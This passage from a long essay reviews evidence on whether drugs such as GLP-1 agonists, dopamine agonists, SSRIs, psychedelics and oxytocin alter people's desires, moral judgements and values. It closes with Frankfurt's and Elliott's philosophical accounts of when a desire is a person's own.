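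The definition of food noise includes only unwanted thoughts, so anyone who loses food noise has lost something she didn't want. But a drug might also reduce welcome thoughts about food. If Ruth used to spend the week happily planning Sunday dinner for twelve, those thoughts weren't food noise, however often she had them. The injection could quieten them anyway, and a questionnaire about unwanted thoughts wouldn't measure that loss.

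A smaller appetite can also change someone's social life without affecting her interest in people. *The Ozempic personality, or how extreme thinness kills pleasure* (Escutia Román, 2026) quotes the journalist Katie Glass, who lost her social life as she lost weight and realised how much of socialising is eating. Ruth may have stopped cooking on Sundays for much the same reason. If so, the drug would have worked as her doctor intended, but she would still see less of her friends.

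### Trials with heavy drinkers

Researchers have studied alcohol more than anything else to test whether the effects extend beyond food. Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, recruited 48 people who were neither seeking treatment nor trying to drink less. Half received semaglutide for nine weeks, at 0.25 mg a week for the first four weeks and 0.5 mg for the next four, with an optional increase to 1 mg in the last week. The full weekly dose for weight loss is 2.4 mg.

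Participants came to a laboratory before treatment and again after eight weeks, and each time the researchers offered them their favourite drink. They could earn money by holding off for up to 50 minutes, and then had two hours to drink as they liked, up to a safe limit. The semaglutide group drank less, with a medium to large standardised effect of −0.48 (95% interval −0.85 to −0.11). However, only 25 people had complete data, partly because some chose not to drink at all. The drug made no difference to whether people drank or how long they held off.

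At home, too, people on semaglutide had less craving and fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they drank on just as many days. Their average consumption over all days did not fall significantly compared with placebo. Semaglutide seems to have affected when people stopped drinking on a given day more than whether they started, and it affects meals in roughly the same way.

The drug weakened these participants' desire to drink, although they were not trying to drink less. They volunteered to take it, and some may have been pleased, but their case differs from that of a patient who asks for help with a craving she hates.

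Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026), in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, studied people who did want help. They randomly assigned 108 patients with obesity and moderate to severe alcohol use disorder to semaglutide, rising to 2.4 mg a week, or to saline injections. Everyone could also have up to ten sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. Patients wore blindfolds and listened to music through headphones during the injections to disguise the click of the semaglutide pen.

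| After 26 weeks | Placebo | Semaglutide |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy drinking days in 30 (about 17 at the start) | about 9 | about 5 |
| Fall in craving score (scale of 0 to 30) | 6.1 | 9.2 |
| Weight lost | 2.2 kg | 11.2 kg |
| Patients who reported nausea | 7% | 57% |

The share of days with heavy drinking fell by 41.1 percentage points on semaglutide and 26.4 on placebo. After adjusting for patients' starting levels, the difference was 13.7 percentage points (95% interval 5.4 to 22.0), or about four days a month. NIH's *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* (2026) gives the difference as 13.7% rather than 13.7 percentage points, which makes the effect sound smaller than it was. The placebo group still drank heavily on about nine days a month, so four fewer days is a reduction of over 40%.

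Many patients could probably guess what they were taking from the nausea or the lack of weight loss, and five people left the placebo group after obtaining semaglutide elsewhere. Guessing could have biased patients' reports of their own drinking, but the researchers also measured phosphatidyl ethanol, a substance that forms in the blood after drinking. It fell by roughly half on semaglutide and did not change on placebo. The placebo group had reported drinking 46% less alcohol, so their reports were probably too optimistic. The semaglutide group reported a 72% fall, which may also have been too optimistic. But guessing which injection you are on can't easily change a blood test, so I think the effect on drinking is real for people like these.

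It is harder to say how far this extends beyond appetite, because drinking alcohol also means consuming calories. In the semaglutide group, people who lost more weight also tended to cut down more on heavy drinking (a correlation of 0.40), while the placebo group showed no such link. Klausen and colleagues did not measure how much people ate, so they can't rule out that patients drank less because they wanted fewer calories of any kind.

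Cigarettes would be a cleaner test because they contain no calories, but the results conflict. Smoking fell more on semaglutide among the 13 smokers in the trial by Hendershot and colleagues, while the drug made no difference among the 31 in the trial by Klausen and colleagues. Both groups are too small to settle the question.

The earlier exenatide trial also suggests that the drugs' effect on drinking is limited. *GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder*, a critical review, reports that exenatide did not significantly reduce heavy drinking among 127 patients over 26 weeks, although scans showed a weaker response to pictures of alcohol in part of the reward system. Only 58 patients completed the trial, according to *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)*. The 30 patients with obesity did drink less, but Brucar and colleagues note that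 lean patients had more heavy drinking days on exenatide. Results from such small subgroups can be misleading, but no trial has yet shown that the drugs help lean people with alcohol problems. The trial also gives reason to be cautious about using brain scans to predict drinking, since the weaker response to alcohol pictures did not come with a significant drop in heavy drinking across the whole group.

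### What medical records can and can't show

Medical records cover far more people. *Associations of semaglutide with incidence and recurrence of alcohol use disorder* (Wang, Volkow and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 83,825 people with obesity to compare patients who took semaglutide with patients who took other anti-obesity drugs. Over 12 months, those on semaglutide had a 50% to 56% lower risk of a first or repeat diagnosis of alcohol use disorder. The researchers found similar results in the records of 598,803 people with type 2 diabetes.

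But nobody assigned these patients to their drugs at random. People who get semaglutide may be richer, better insured or more determined to improve their health. Doctors' choices could also distort the comparison. For example, one weight-loss pill contains naltrexone, which also treats alcohol use disorder. A doctor worried about a patient's drinking might well choose that pill over semaglutide, and the group on other drugs would then start with more people who had drinking problems.

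Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the records, but not for those that don't. There is a standard way to calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the whole result. If *R* is the risk ratio, written as a number above 1, the answer is

$$R + \sqrt{R(R-1)}$$

For a halved risk, *R* is 2 and the answer is about 3.4. The hidden factor would have to be about 3.4 times as common in one group as in the other and also multiply the risk of a diagnosis by about 3.4. That is a lot for a single factor, but several weaker ones together could have the same effect.

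A diagnosis is also a crude measure of craving, because a patient who drinks as much as ever but sees her doctor less often may never be diagnosed. The records support the trials and suggest that the effect may extend beyond people who seek treatment, but they can't show what patients wanted or whether they were glad to want it less.

### Willingness to make an effort

*Semaglutide and Effort-Based Decision-Making in Major Depressive Disorder* (Gill et al., 2026) reports the one randomised trial that tested over several months whether a GLP-1 drug changes people's willingness to work for rewards unrelated to food. For 16 weeks, 72 people with depression and a BMI of at least 25 received either oral semaglutide or a placebo on top of their usual treatment. They then chose repeatedly between an easy task with a small reward and a harder one that might earn them more money. Those on semaglutide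 became more willing to choose the harder task when the expected reward was high, the opposite of what we would expect if the drug caused a general loss of motivation.

A simple model helps to show what changed. Suppose that someone can accept or refuse an offer of reward *R* for effort *E*. The probability of accepting is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(\alpha + \beta_R R - \beta_E E)\right)}$$

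Here β_R is sensitivity to reward, β_E is sensitivity to effort, and α is a general readiness to say yes. In their own model of the choices, Gill and colleagues found that semaglutide reduced sensitivity to effort. With invented values of 0 for α, 1 for β_R and 4 for the reward, lowering β_E from 1 to 0.75 raises the chance of accepting a hard task (*E* = 4) from 50% to 73%, but raises the chance of accepting an easy one (*E* = 1) only from 95% to 96%. If Ruth's injection worked like this, she would go to more choir rehearsals on winter evenings.

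The trial is not strong evidence that semaglutide restores motivation in general. It was designed to study cognitive problems in depression, and the effort task was a secondary analysis with modest statistical support (p = 0.02 for the main effect). Researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to RCT which looks at semaglutide and motivation in depression* also pointed to the small sample, signs that some participants knew what they were taking, and the lack of any measure of anhedonia. The effect on motivation was independent of changes in depression, so it was not just a result of improved mood.

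In *Computational phenotyping of effort-based decision-making in type-2 diabetes on and off semaglutide*, Mehrhof, Fleming and Nord (2026) expected a similar benefit in people with diabetes but didn't find one. They compared 58 people taking semaglutide with 54 who had never taken a GLP-1 drug. Participants earned points by clicking fast, at speeds tailored to each person's ability. The groups did not differ significantly in any of the three quantities in the formula, or in questionnaire scores for anhedonia and apathy. Twenty-five of the semaglutide users took the test both one day and six days after an injection, and the timing made no difference.

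This study was not randomised, and the people on semaglutide had more advanced disease, so a benefit from the drug could have offset the effects of worse health. A study this small would also usually miss a difference much smaller than half a standard deviation. Still, if semaglutide routinely made people apathetic, the questionnaires should have shown some sign of it, especially since the people taking it were already sicker.

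The study also included many people who, like Ruth, take both kinds of drug. Of the 58 semaglutide users, 30 were on an antidepressant, compared with 16 of the 54 others. The sample came from an online panel and can't give a national rate, but it suggests that people who take one drug are more likely to take the other. If so, estimates of how many people take both will be too low when they treat the two as unrelated. Among all the participants with diabetes, those on antidepressants were no less willing to accept effort than the rest. That is mildly reassuring, although the researchers did not test whether the two drugs act differently in combination.

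Two experiments by Hanssen and colleagues suggest the effect of liraglutide, a GLP-1 drug, depends on a person's metabolism. In the first, as Brucar and colleagues report, a dose improved learning in people with insulin resistance, whose bodies respond poorly to insulin. They adjusted their expectations faster after surprising outcomes, and the related brain signals grew stronger. People with normal insulin sensitivity showed no significant change in the brain. In the second experiment, which the 2025 review by Mehrhof and colleagues describes, hunger normally made people more willing to work. Insulin resistance weakened this effect, and liraglutide restored it.

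Perhaps GLP-1 drugs restore motivation that poor metabolic health has reduced and do little for anyone else. This would fit the trial by Gill and colleagues, whose participants were all overweight or obese. But people with diabetes should then benefit as much as anyone, and the comparison of people on and off semaglutide found no sign that they do. The studies so far conflict on whether the drugs improve motivation, but none found a clear loss.

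Riccardo De Giorgi, a psychiatrist at Oxford, told Bennett that his team had tested 70 healthy volunteers on tasks involving reward and effort one week after a single injection of semaglutide. He expected "quite convincing evidence" of an effect on the reward system, but the team had not published its results by August 2026. Even a clear result would not show what happens after a year of weekly injections.

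### Reports of flatness

Some users say the drugs have left them flat, joyless or "meh". Fink-Jensen, who led the trial of semaglutide in Copenhagen, told Bennett this was hearsay, with no clinical data behind it. De Giorgi said that if some people report the effect, it is probably real, but nobody yet knows why it affects one person and not another.

The two partly answer different questions. The evidence favours Fink-Jensen on whether the drugs commonly make people joyless. Hendershot and colleagues found no significant effect on depression scores. In the Copenhagen trial, patients' ratings of their psychological health improved slightly more on semaglutide than on placebo, though weight loss could explain that.

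However, trials of this size could easily miss a rare effect. If semaglutide caused flatness in one person in fifty, a group of 54 patients would have about a one-in-three chance of including nobody affected. Patients also may not think to mention loss of interest if nobody asks about it.

The number of online complaints isn't strong evidence either. About 30 million US adults take these drugs. If 1% of them lost interest in their hobbies in a given year for unrelated reasons, 300,000 people could plausibly blame the drug.

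Some weak clinical data existed by the time Bennett's article appeared. *Resolution of anhedonia-like symptoms in patients treated for obesity with tirzepatide* (Nadolsky, Kessel and colleagues, 2026) describes three women taking 15 mg of tirzepatide a week, the highest dose. The first, aged 62, had no history of depression and had lost 26% of her weight. She no longer felt like exercising and had lost interest in her hobbies. Her desire to exercise and her interest in her hobbies came back when she cut the dose to 10 mg. She then raised it to 12.5 mg and later to 15 mg because her weight loss had stalled, and the lack of motivation quickly returned. It improved at 10 mg and went away at 5 mg.

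This is the most convincing of the three cases, because her symptoms fell, rose and fell again with the dose. Severe undereating can also make people listless, but her weight held steady at both the high and low doses, so she probably wasn't starving herself. But she knew which dose she was taking, so she could have felt better because she expected to.

The second woman, aged 36, had a history of depression and said this felt different from it. She knew she should exercise but couldn't get herself to do it. She improved on a lower dose of tirzepatide and improved further with bupropion, an antidepressant, so it is hard to say how much the tirzepatide contributed to her symptoms. She had also joined the clinic after seeing an online discussion about tirzepatide and anhedonia, which may have influenced how she interpreted them.

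The third, aged 64, stopped for four weeks because of surgery to remove loose skin and restarted at 7.5 mg. She realised only then how much drive she had lost. She said she had felt "kind of flat" and used to hesitate over the question about depression on medical forms. On the full dose she had kept to very basic meals and minimal exercise. Now she enjoyed preparing food again and looked forward to exercising. The surgery may have made exercise more pleasant, but her case shows how a survey of current users could miss changes so gradual that people don't notice them.

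Nadolsky and colleagues had no comparison group and did not use a standard test for anhedonia. Three of the four researchers work for the online clinic that treated the women. The case report *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes a man whose depression appeared after his dose rose to 7 mg and returned when his doctors tried the drug again. They had left only two weeks between attempts, so some of the drug was still in his body. These cases make it plausible that high doses cause a loss of interest in a few people, but they can't show how common this is.

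Losing interest in exercise or one's children is very different from losing food noise, even if both turn out to involve the same brain circuits. The second woman in the case series had worked to lose weight partly so she could be active with her children, then found she wasn't enjoying it. She still thought she should exercise, so her values probably hadn't changed.

### How long the effects last

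The effects on craving may fade even while people continue the drug. Brucar and colleagues found that the brain's reward areas usually respond less to pictures of food soon after treatment begins. With exenatide, this effect was present at about ten days and gone by 16 weeks. With tirzepatide, it was present at three weeks and no longer significant at six. People kept losing weight in both cases, so continuing to eat less may not depend on a weaker response to food cues.

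Brucar and colleagues also describe one patient taking tirzepatide who had electrodes implanted in the nucleus accumbens as part of an experimental treatment for loss of control over eating. For a few months, the patient had far fewer episodes of severe preoccupation with food, and a pattern of electrical activity associated with them disappeared. Both returned between the fifth and seventh months, while the patient was on the maximum dose. If this is common, some people will have half a year of relief before their old cravings return.

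The women in the case series stopped feeling flat within weeks or months of moving to a lower dose, and they kept off the weight they had lost. This suggests that the flatness is reversible and that patients may not have to give up their interests to keep the weight off. But Nadolsky and colleagues set out to report cases that resolved, so their series can't show how often flatness persists.

There is even less evidence about what happens to drinking after treatment ends. Klausen and colleagues arranged for a doctor to phone the participants five weeks after the trial to check for side effects, but they collected no data on alcohol after week 26, so it is unknown whether the patients' craving returned when the injections stopped.

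## Which other drugs shift what people want, believe or judge?

The clearest example of a medicine changing what people pursue comes from Parkinson's disease. Some patients who rarely gambled before start gambling away their savings while taking a common type of Parkinson's drug, and many recover after they stop taking it. The evidence for other drugs is weaker. Researchers have altered healthy volunteers' moral choices with a single dose of a drug. Studies of psychedelics report longer-lasting changes but can't easily show what caused them. When researchers repeated the experiment behind the best-known claim about the hormone oxytocin, they didn't get the same result.

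### Gambling, shopping and sex on dopamine agonists

Parkinson's disease destroys neurons that supply dopamine to the brain areas that control movement. Patients can take levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, or a dopamine agonist such as pramipexole or ropinirole, which activates dopamine receptors directly. Doctors also prescribe low doses of agonists for restless legs syndrome, and other agonists to shrink prolactinomas, benign tumours of the pituitary gland.

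Some people on these drugs develop an impulse control disorder, meaning they repeatedly fail to resist an urge even though acting on it harms them or others. The usual forms are gambling, compulsive buying, compulsive sexual behaviour and binge eating. The review *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Scanferla and Djamshidian, 2026) describes patients whose disorder led to bankruptcy, divorce or prison. It also describes "reckless generosity", in which patients give away so much that it damages their finances and relationships.

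The largest survey, DOMINION, covered 3,090 patients at 46 clinics in the US and Canada. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* says the researchers, who had a manufacturer's support, interviewed a random sample of patients attending scheduled visits. About 14% had an impulse control disorder, and a third of those had more than one, according to the German guideline *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*. The rate was 17% among patients on an agonist and 7% among the rest. In early conference results reported by MDedge, every type of disorder was at least twice as common among patients on an agonist. Compulsive buying, for example, affected 7.2% of them and 2.9% of the others, and gambling affected 3.5% and 1.6%.

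A one-off survey misses impulse control disorders that have already passed or have yet to begin. In *Data from: Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol, 2019), specialists interviewed 411 patients every year for up to five years. Of the 306 who had no disorder at the start, an estimated 46% developed one within five years. The estimate was 52% for those who had ever taken an agonist (95% interval 42% to 62%) and 12% for those who never had (5% to 30%).

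Fewer than half of patients have a disorder at any one time. In the same study, 20% had one at the first visit and 33% after five years. In ICARUS, another large study, the share stayed between 26.5% and 29.3% over two years, according to *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson's disease*. The five-year figures may be too high for patients in general. The American Academy of Neurology's press release *Half of Those on Parkinson's Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018) notes that the participants were fairly young, and that younger patients are more likely both to get agonists and to develop these disorders.

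### Why the drug is the likely cause

The patients in these studies were not randomly assigned to their drugs, so the difference in age could explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Corvol found that disorders were 4.2 times as common among people who had ever taken an agonist. By the formula applied earlier to semaglutide and alcohol records, to account for the whole association, a hidden factor would have to be about eight times as common among agonist users and also multiply the risk by about eight. Even at the bottom of the 95% interval (a ratio of 1.8), both numbers would have to be about three. The risk also rose with the dose and length of treatment.

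Parkinson's disease itself is unlikely to cause impulse control symptoms. *Screening for impulse control symptoms in patients with de novo Parkinson disease* compared 168 newly diagnosed, untreated patients with 143 healthy people and found similar rates. For example, 3.0% of the patients and 2.1% of the healthy group had symptoms of compulsive buying, while binge eating was more common in the healthy group. Dopamine agonists also cause these symptoms in people without Parkinson's. *Treatment of Prolactinoma* reports impulse control disorders in 8% to 25% of people taking agonists for these pituitary tumours, though neither dose nor duration predicted who would be affected.

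Randomised trials would be the best test, and the few that exist give modest support. McAllister-Williams and Goudie found an increase in impulsive symptoms among people with bipolar depression in *A randomised double-blind, placebo-controlled trial of pramipexole in addition to mood stabilisers*. The Medicine Maker reports two cases of impulse control disorder in a larger trial in treatment-resistant depression. But *Pramipexole Augmentation for Treatment-Resistant Unipolar and Bipolar Depression in the Real World*, a meta-analysis, found no cases of gambling or compulsive shopping. Either people with depression are less susceptible or the studies were too small to detect these effects.

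A plausible explanation for the high rates in Parkinson's is that the disease damages the movement system much more than the reward system. A dose that restores movement may therefore overstimulate the reward system. Scanferla and Djamshidian also report that patients on medication tend to learn better from gains than from losses, and that this bias is stronger in those with impulse control disorders.

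A small change to the learning model described for SSRIs shows how this could lead to gambling. Suppose a bet wins one unit with probability *p* and otherwise loses one unit. If the gambler learns from wins at rate α₊ and from losses at rate α₋, her estimate of the bet's value settles, on average, at

$$V = \frac{\alpha_+\,p - \alpha_-(1-p)}{\alpha_+\,p + \alpha_-(1-p)}$$

A bet that wins 40% of the time loses 0.2 units on average. If she learns equally fast from wins and losses, *V* is correct at −0.2. If she learns only half as fast from losses, *V* rises to about +0.14, and she will think a losing bet is a good one. She could then gamble away her savings without caring any less about money. Another theory, incentive sensitisation, is that repeated stimulation makes people want a reward more without liking it more. Under either theory, a person's behaviour can change greatly while their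 values stay the same.

The risk is highest with pramipexole, followed by ropinirole, while patients on levodopa alone have rates only slightly above those of the general population. A newer agonist, tavapadon, avoids the receptors that researchers mainly blame. Ciccone (2026), in *FDA Approves Tavapadon for the Treatment of Parkinson Disease*, reports that its US label still carries a warning about compulsive gambling and shopping, and that no trial has compared it directly with the older agonists.

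### What happens when patients stop

Impulse control disorders often go away after the patient stops taking the agonist, but this can take a long time. In Corvol's study, researchers followed 30 people with a disorder who stopped the drug, and half were free of the disorder after a year. Scanferla and Djamshidian estimate that stopping relieves the disorder in 40% to 80% of patients.

Some of these patients might have improved anyway. *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease and RBD* describes second interviews with 28 patients at least a year after the first. Half had improved and 29% had got worse, although only one of the 23 people on agonists had stopped taking them. Some of the others may have reduced their dose, but the result suggests that impulse control disorders can also improve or worsen while patients stay on the drugs.

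Movement may get worse when a patient stops taking a dopamine agonist, and a sudden stop can cause a withdrawal syndrome, so doctors often switch the patient to levodopa. A few patients become addicted to the dopamine medication itself and keep demanding higher doses. In one retrospective analysis, about half of these patients still had symptoms when they died, even though their doctors had gradually reduced the medication. Dopamine agonists clearly pass the tests of cause and reach, but the result on persistence depends on the patient. Debts and broken marriages can also remain after the urge that led to them has gone.

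### Patients who don't mention it

Doctors prescribed the newer agonists for several years before they recognised the problem. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* (Staubo, Størset and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which few patients mentioned impulse control problems unless an interviewer asked. In the American Academy of Neurology release, the neurologist Laura Boylan suggests that patients may be ashamed, may not connect the behaviour with their illness, or may not consider it a problem.

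These explanations imply very different things about whether someone's values have changed. A man who hides his gambling from his wife knows he gambles and probably wishes he didn't, but one who sees nothing wrong with it may have lost insight into his condition, or may now judge gambling by a different standard.

Researchers have tried to measure patients' insight by asking their partners and relatives the same questions. In an earlier Swiss study of 64 patient-caregiver pairs, caregivers reported more hypersexuality and compulsive medication use in the patients than the patients did themselves. Staubo and colleagues repeated the comparison with 42 pairs in Norway and Sweden and found no consistent difference on the main questionnaire. Scores averaged 8.7 from patients and 8.4 from caregivers, though individual pairs often disagreed widely. Five patients scored above the cut-off for a disorder,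 but only two of their caregivers agreed. The three cases that caregivers missed all involved hypersexuality, which is easy to hide.

This is some evidence that patients often know what they are doing, but the sample probably leaves out many who don't. Patients chose their own caregivers, fewer than half of the people in the wider project had caregiver data, and someone who thinks nothing is wrong may be less likely to join such a study. *The Role of Self-Awareness and Cognitive Dysfunction in Parkinson's Disease* also found no loss of self-awareness in patients with impulse control disorders, but it compared only 17 of them with 17 others. Patients are well known to under-report the problem to doctors, but it is much less clear how many don't notice it.

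Scanferla and Djamshidian describe a patient on rising doses of pramipexole who adopted cats and felt an uncontrollable urge to kill them. Todd, Schenck and colleagues (2026), in *A First Case of Compulsive Amnestic Sleep-Related Shopping Induced by Pramipexole Therapy*, report on a patient with restless legs who shopped while asleep. The shopping ended after the patient stopped the drug. Neither case looks like a change in values, since the first patient was distressed and confused by the urge and the second didn't remember shopping. Reckless generosity is harder to classify, because a patient may be proud of it.

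### Paying to prevent an electric shock

Experiments on moral choice test something closer to values, but with much smaller samples and single doses. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior*, Crockett, Clark and colleagues (2010) gave citalopram, an SSRI, to about 30 healthy volunteers, who also took a placebo and a comparison drug on other days. The volunteers then judged dilemmas such as whether it is acceptable to kill one innocent person to save five. On citalopram, they were more likely to judge the harmful act unacceptable, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. They were also less likely to reject unfair offers in a bargaining game where rejecting an offer costs the other player money.

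People's answers about imaginary killings may not predict how they treat anyone, so Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) used real money and real pain in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*. In one experiment, 89 healthy volunteers took either 30 mg of citalopram or a placebo, and in another, 86 took either 150 mg of levodopa or a placebo. The researchers first adjusted an electric shock so that each person found it mildly painful. Each volunteer then made 172 choices between options that combined different amounts of money with different numbers of shocks. The volunteer always received the money, but the shocks went to the volunteer in some choices and to an anonymous stranger in others. At the end, a computer picked one choice and the researchers carried it out.

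Leaving aside a term for loss aversion, their model of the choices was

$$\Delta V = (1-\kappa)\,\Delta m - \kappa\,\Delta s$$

where Δ*V* is the subjective value of switching to the other option, Δ*m* is the extra money and Δ*s* is the number of extra shocks. The parameter κ measures harm aversion. At zero, the person accepts any number of shocks for a profit. The two options are equally attractive when each shock brings κ/(1 − κ) in extra money, so this ratio is the person's price per shock.

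On placebo, volunteers wanted more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves, a pattern the researchers call hyperaltruism. Citalopram raised the price of a shock from 44p to 73p for a stranger and from 35p to 60p for oneself. These are increases of about 70%, though Crockett and colleagues say that the price nearly doubled. If the model counts money in pounds, κ for strangers rose from about 0.31 to 0.42. Over the whole experiment, people on citalopram chose about 35 fewer shocks for the stranger and 30 fewer for themselves. The published statistics imply medium-sized standardised effects of roughly 0.5 for strangers and 0.6 for oneself.

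Citalopram did not change people's pain thresholds, so it probably didn't make the shocks hurt more. The effect was larger in volunteers who received more of the drug for their body weight, which supports the view that the drug caused it. But citalopram raised the price people put on their own pain as much as the price they put on other people's, so it doesn't seem to have made them more altruistic. Crockett and colleagues think it changed how people weigh harms against gains in general. This fits an idea in the review *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* that serotonin helps people hold back when they expect something unpleasant.

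Levodopa had a weaker effect. It reduced hyperaltruism, with a standardised effect of about 0.45, and people on the drug chose about ten more shocks for the stranger. A shift in how people treat strangers relative to themselves would be closer to a change in values than general caution is. But the reduction was only just significant (p = 0.04), and the corresponding effect in the raw choices wasn't significant (p = 0.084). A direct comparison also didn't show that levodopa affected hyperaltruism differently from citalopram.

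The placebo groups in both experiments charged more for a stranger's pain than for their own, as people had in earlier work. The drug effects have less support because each comes from a single experiment. The closest test of longer treatment is the escitalopram experiment by Langley and colleagues, which found no significant difference in moral judgement. Its volunteers did a different task, with no shocks to buy or sell, so it isn't a failed replication. We can infer little from the effects of a single dose about someone like Ruth, who has taken an SSRI for ten years.

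The results may not apply to patients either. An article in The Conversation notes that depressed people start from a different baseline, so the drug might restore their earlier moral thinking or have no effect. The article also argues that a subtle effect could matter if enough people take the drug, which is true only if the effect lasts.

Other common drugs may alter moral judgement. Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues gave healthy volunteers 40 mg of propranolol, a heart drug, or a placebo (*Beta adrenergic blockade reduces utilitarian judgement*, 2013). Those on propranolol were less willing to endorse harming one person for the greater good, although their mood hadn't changed. This experiment also used hypothetical dilemmas and a single dose, so it is weak evidence about people who take the drug every day.

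### Psychedelics, openness and the nature of mind

People often say that psychedelics permanently changed their outlook, and some studies report changes that outlast the drug by months. This evidence is still weaker than that from the shock experiments, because people who take a large dose of psilocybin, the active ingredient in magic mushrooms, can almost always tell.

MacLean, Johnson and Griffiths (2011), in *Mystical experiences occasioned by the hallucinogen psilocybin lead to increases in the personality domain of openness*, analysed questionnaires from 52 healthy volunteers. Openness covers imagination, curiosity and interest in new ideas, and it usually changes little in adults. Volunteers' openness rose after a high dose of psilocybin, and among those who had a mystical experience during the session, it was still higher more than a year later. But people who volunteer for a psilocybin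 study may already be hoping to change, and researchers can't randomly assign who has a mystical experience.

A later comparison weakens the claim that psilocybin has a special effect on openness. In the trial of psilocybin and escitalopram mentioned earlier, the increase in openness did not differ significantly between the two drugs. Both groups also had psychological support, which could have contributed to the increase.

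Beliefs may shift as well. Timmermann and colleagues (2021), in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, surveyed people before and after they attended psychedelic ceremonies, starting with 866 respondents. People became less inclined to think that everything is physical and more inclined towards panpsychism, the view that consciousness exists throughout nature. These shifts lasted at least six months. The survey had no control group, and the ceremonies themselves could have influenced people's beliefs. More impressionable people changed more, as we'd expect if the setting or the company mattered. Data from the trial of psilocybin and escitalopram suggested a similar shift in beliefs, but those patients could usually tell which drug they had taken.

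Nayak and colleagues (2024) found a narrower effect in *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception But do not Change Atheist-Believer Status*. After using psychedelics, people attributed more consciousness to a range of living and non-living things, but their religious and metaphysical beliefs changed little or not at all. Seeing more things as conscious could still influence values indirectly, since someone who comes to think that insects can suffer has a reason to treat them differently. Researchers could better test the drug's role by comparing several doses and not telling volunteers which beliefs they plan to measure.

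### Oxytocin and trust

In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans*, Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues (2005) had men play an investment game after using a nasal spray containing oxytocin or a placebo. An investor could send money to a stranger, the experimenters tripled it, and the stranger decided how much to return. Of the 29 investors given oxytocin, 45% sent everything they could, compared with 21% of the 29 given the placebo. The result made oxytocin famous as the "trust hormone". But the study was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 47 percentage points.

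Declerck, Boone and colleagues (2020), in *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust*, repeated the experiment with 677 men and published their plan beforehand. Oxytocin did not increase trust under the conditions that matched the original. Exploratory analyses suggested a possible effect in less trusting men in a different version of the game, but that would need its own test. Ernst Fehr, who had worked on the original experiment, was also on the replication team.

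Small studies can mislead in this way even when everyone is careful. With *n* people in each of two groups, the smallest standardised difference that reaches statistical significance is roughly

$$d_{\min} \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With 29 people in each group, the difference between groups must be at least about 0.53 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If a drug's true effect were 0.2, only about one such experiment in ten would find a significant result, and that experiment would overstate the effect by a factor of at least 2.6. Journals are more likely to publish that experiment than any of the other nine.

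For the shock experiments, which had about 43 people in each group, the threshold is about 0.43. The effects of citalopram on strangers' pain and of levodopa on hyperaltruism were only slightly larger. They may well be real, but are probably smaller than published. The evidence on dopamine agonists doesn't have this weakness, because it comes from thousands of patients and several independent studies agree.

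### How the drugs compare

| Drug | What shifts | Strength of evidence | Does it reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine agonists | Urges to gamble, buy, have sex or eat | Strong, though mostly not from randomised trials | Often after stopping, sometimes slowly or not at all |
| GLP-1 drugs | Appetite and craving for alcohol | Strong for appetite; good for alcohol in people with obesity; weak for general loss of interest | Loss of interest cleared on lower doses in a few cases; unknown for alcohol |
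| SSRIs, taken for weeks or longer | Strength of emotion and how rewards guide choices | Moderate; the affected part of learning is disputed | Probably, but few studies have checked |
| Citalopram, single dose | The price people put on pain, their own or a stranger's | Limited: one experiment with 89 people, with some support from an earlier one | Not tested |
| Levodopa, single dose | The extra weight people give to a stranger's pain | Weak: one borderline result | Not tested |
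| Propranolol, single dose | Judgements about harmful acts in hypothetical dilemmas | Weak | Not tested |
| Psychedelics | Openness and beliefs about consciousness | Weak on cause, with mixed later results | Some reported changes lasted six months or more |
| Oxytocin | Trust in strangers | The main claim failed in a large replication | No established effect to reverse |

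## Whose approval counts: the person before, during or after the drug?

Ruth regrets none of the changes in her life, but she is taking both drugs when she says so. If they have affected what she cares about, they may also have affected how she judges the result. At 38 she had no idea her life might turn out like this, and she has never stopped the drugs long enough to look back on it without them. Philosophers disagree about how much her approval should count, and patients' opinions of their drugs often depend on when someone asks.

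### Frankfurt's addicts

The idea that approval makes a desire one's own owes most to Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, which compares several kinds of addict. The unwilling addict craves a drug but has a second-order desire that the craving not move him to act. When it does anyway, he can complain that "a force other than his own" moved him, as quoted in course notes from Pomona College. The willing addict has the same craving and is happy to act on it. A third addict, the "wanton", doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

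Someone troubled by food noise is much like the unwilling addict, and a GLP-1 drug helps the side she was already on.

Under the strict version of this view, a desire is the person's own if it fits their higher-order attitudes at the time, regardless of where those attitudes came from or whether they are well informed (*Personal Autonomy*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002). This is a problem when a drug may have altered the attitudes too. In *The Degradation Drug*, the bioethicist Carl Elliott interviewed Marc Mancini, a former college professor who took the dopamine agonist pramipexole. Mancini emptied his bank account and sold a $1.2 million house to cover gambling debts. He occasionally asked himself what he was doing, then decided that it was fun and so couldn't be bad. As long as he thought so, under the strict view, the gambling was his own.

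Elliott borrows an example from Wittgenstein to explain why this seems wrong. A man walks around a room as he pleases, while a professor downstairs controls all his movements with a crank. If you asked the man whether he was free, he would say yes, and if you hadn't seen the professor, you would believe him.

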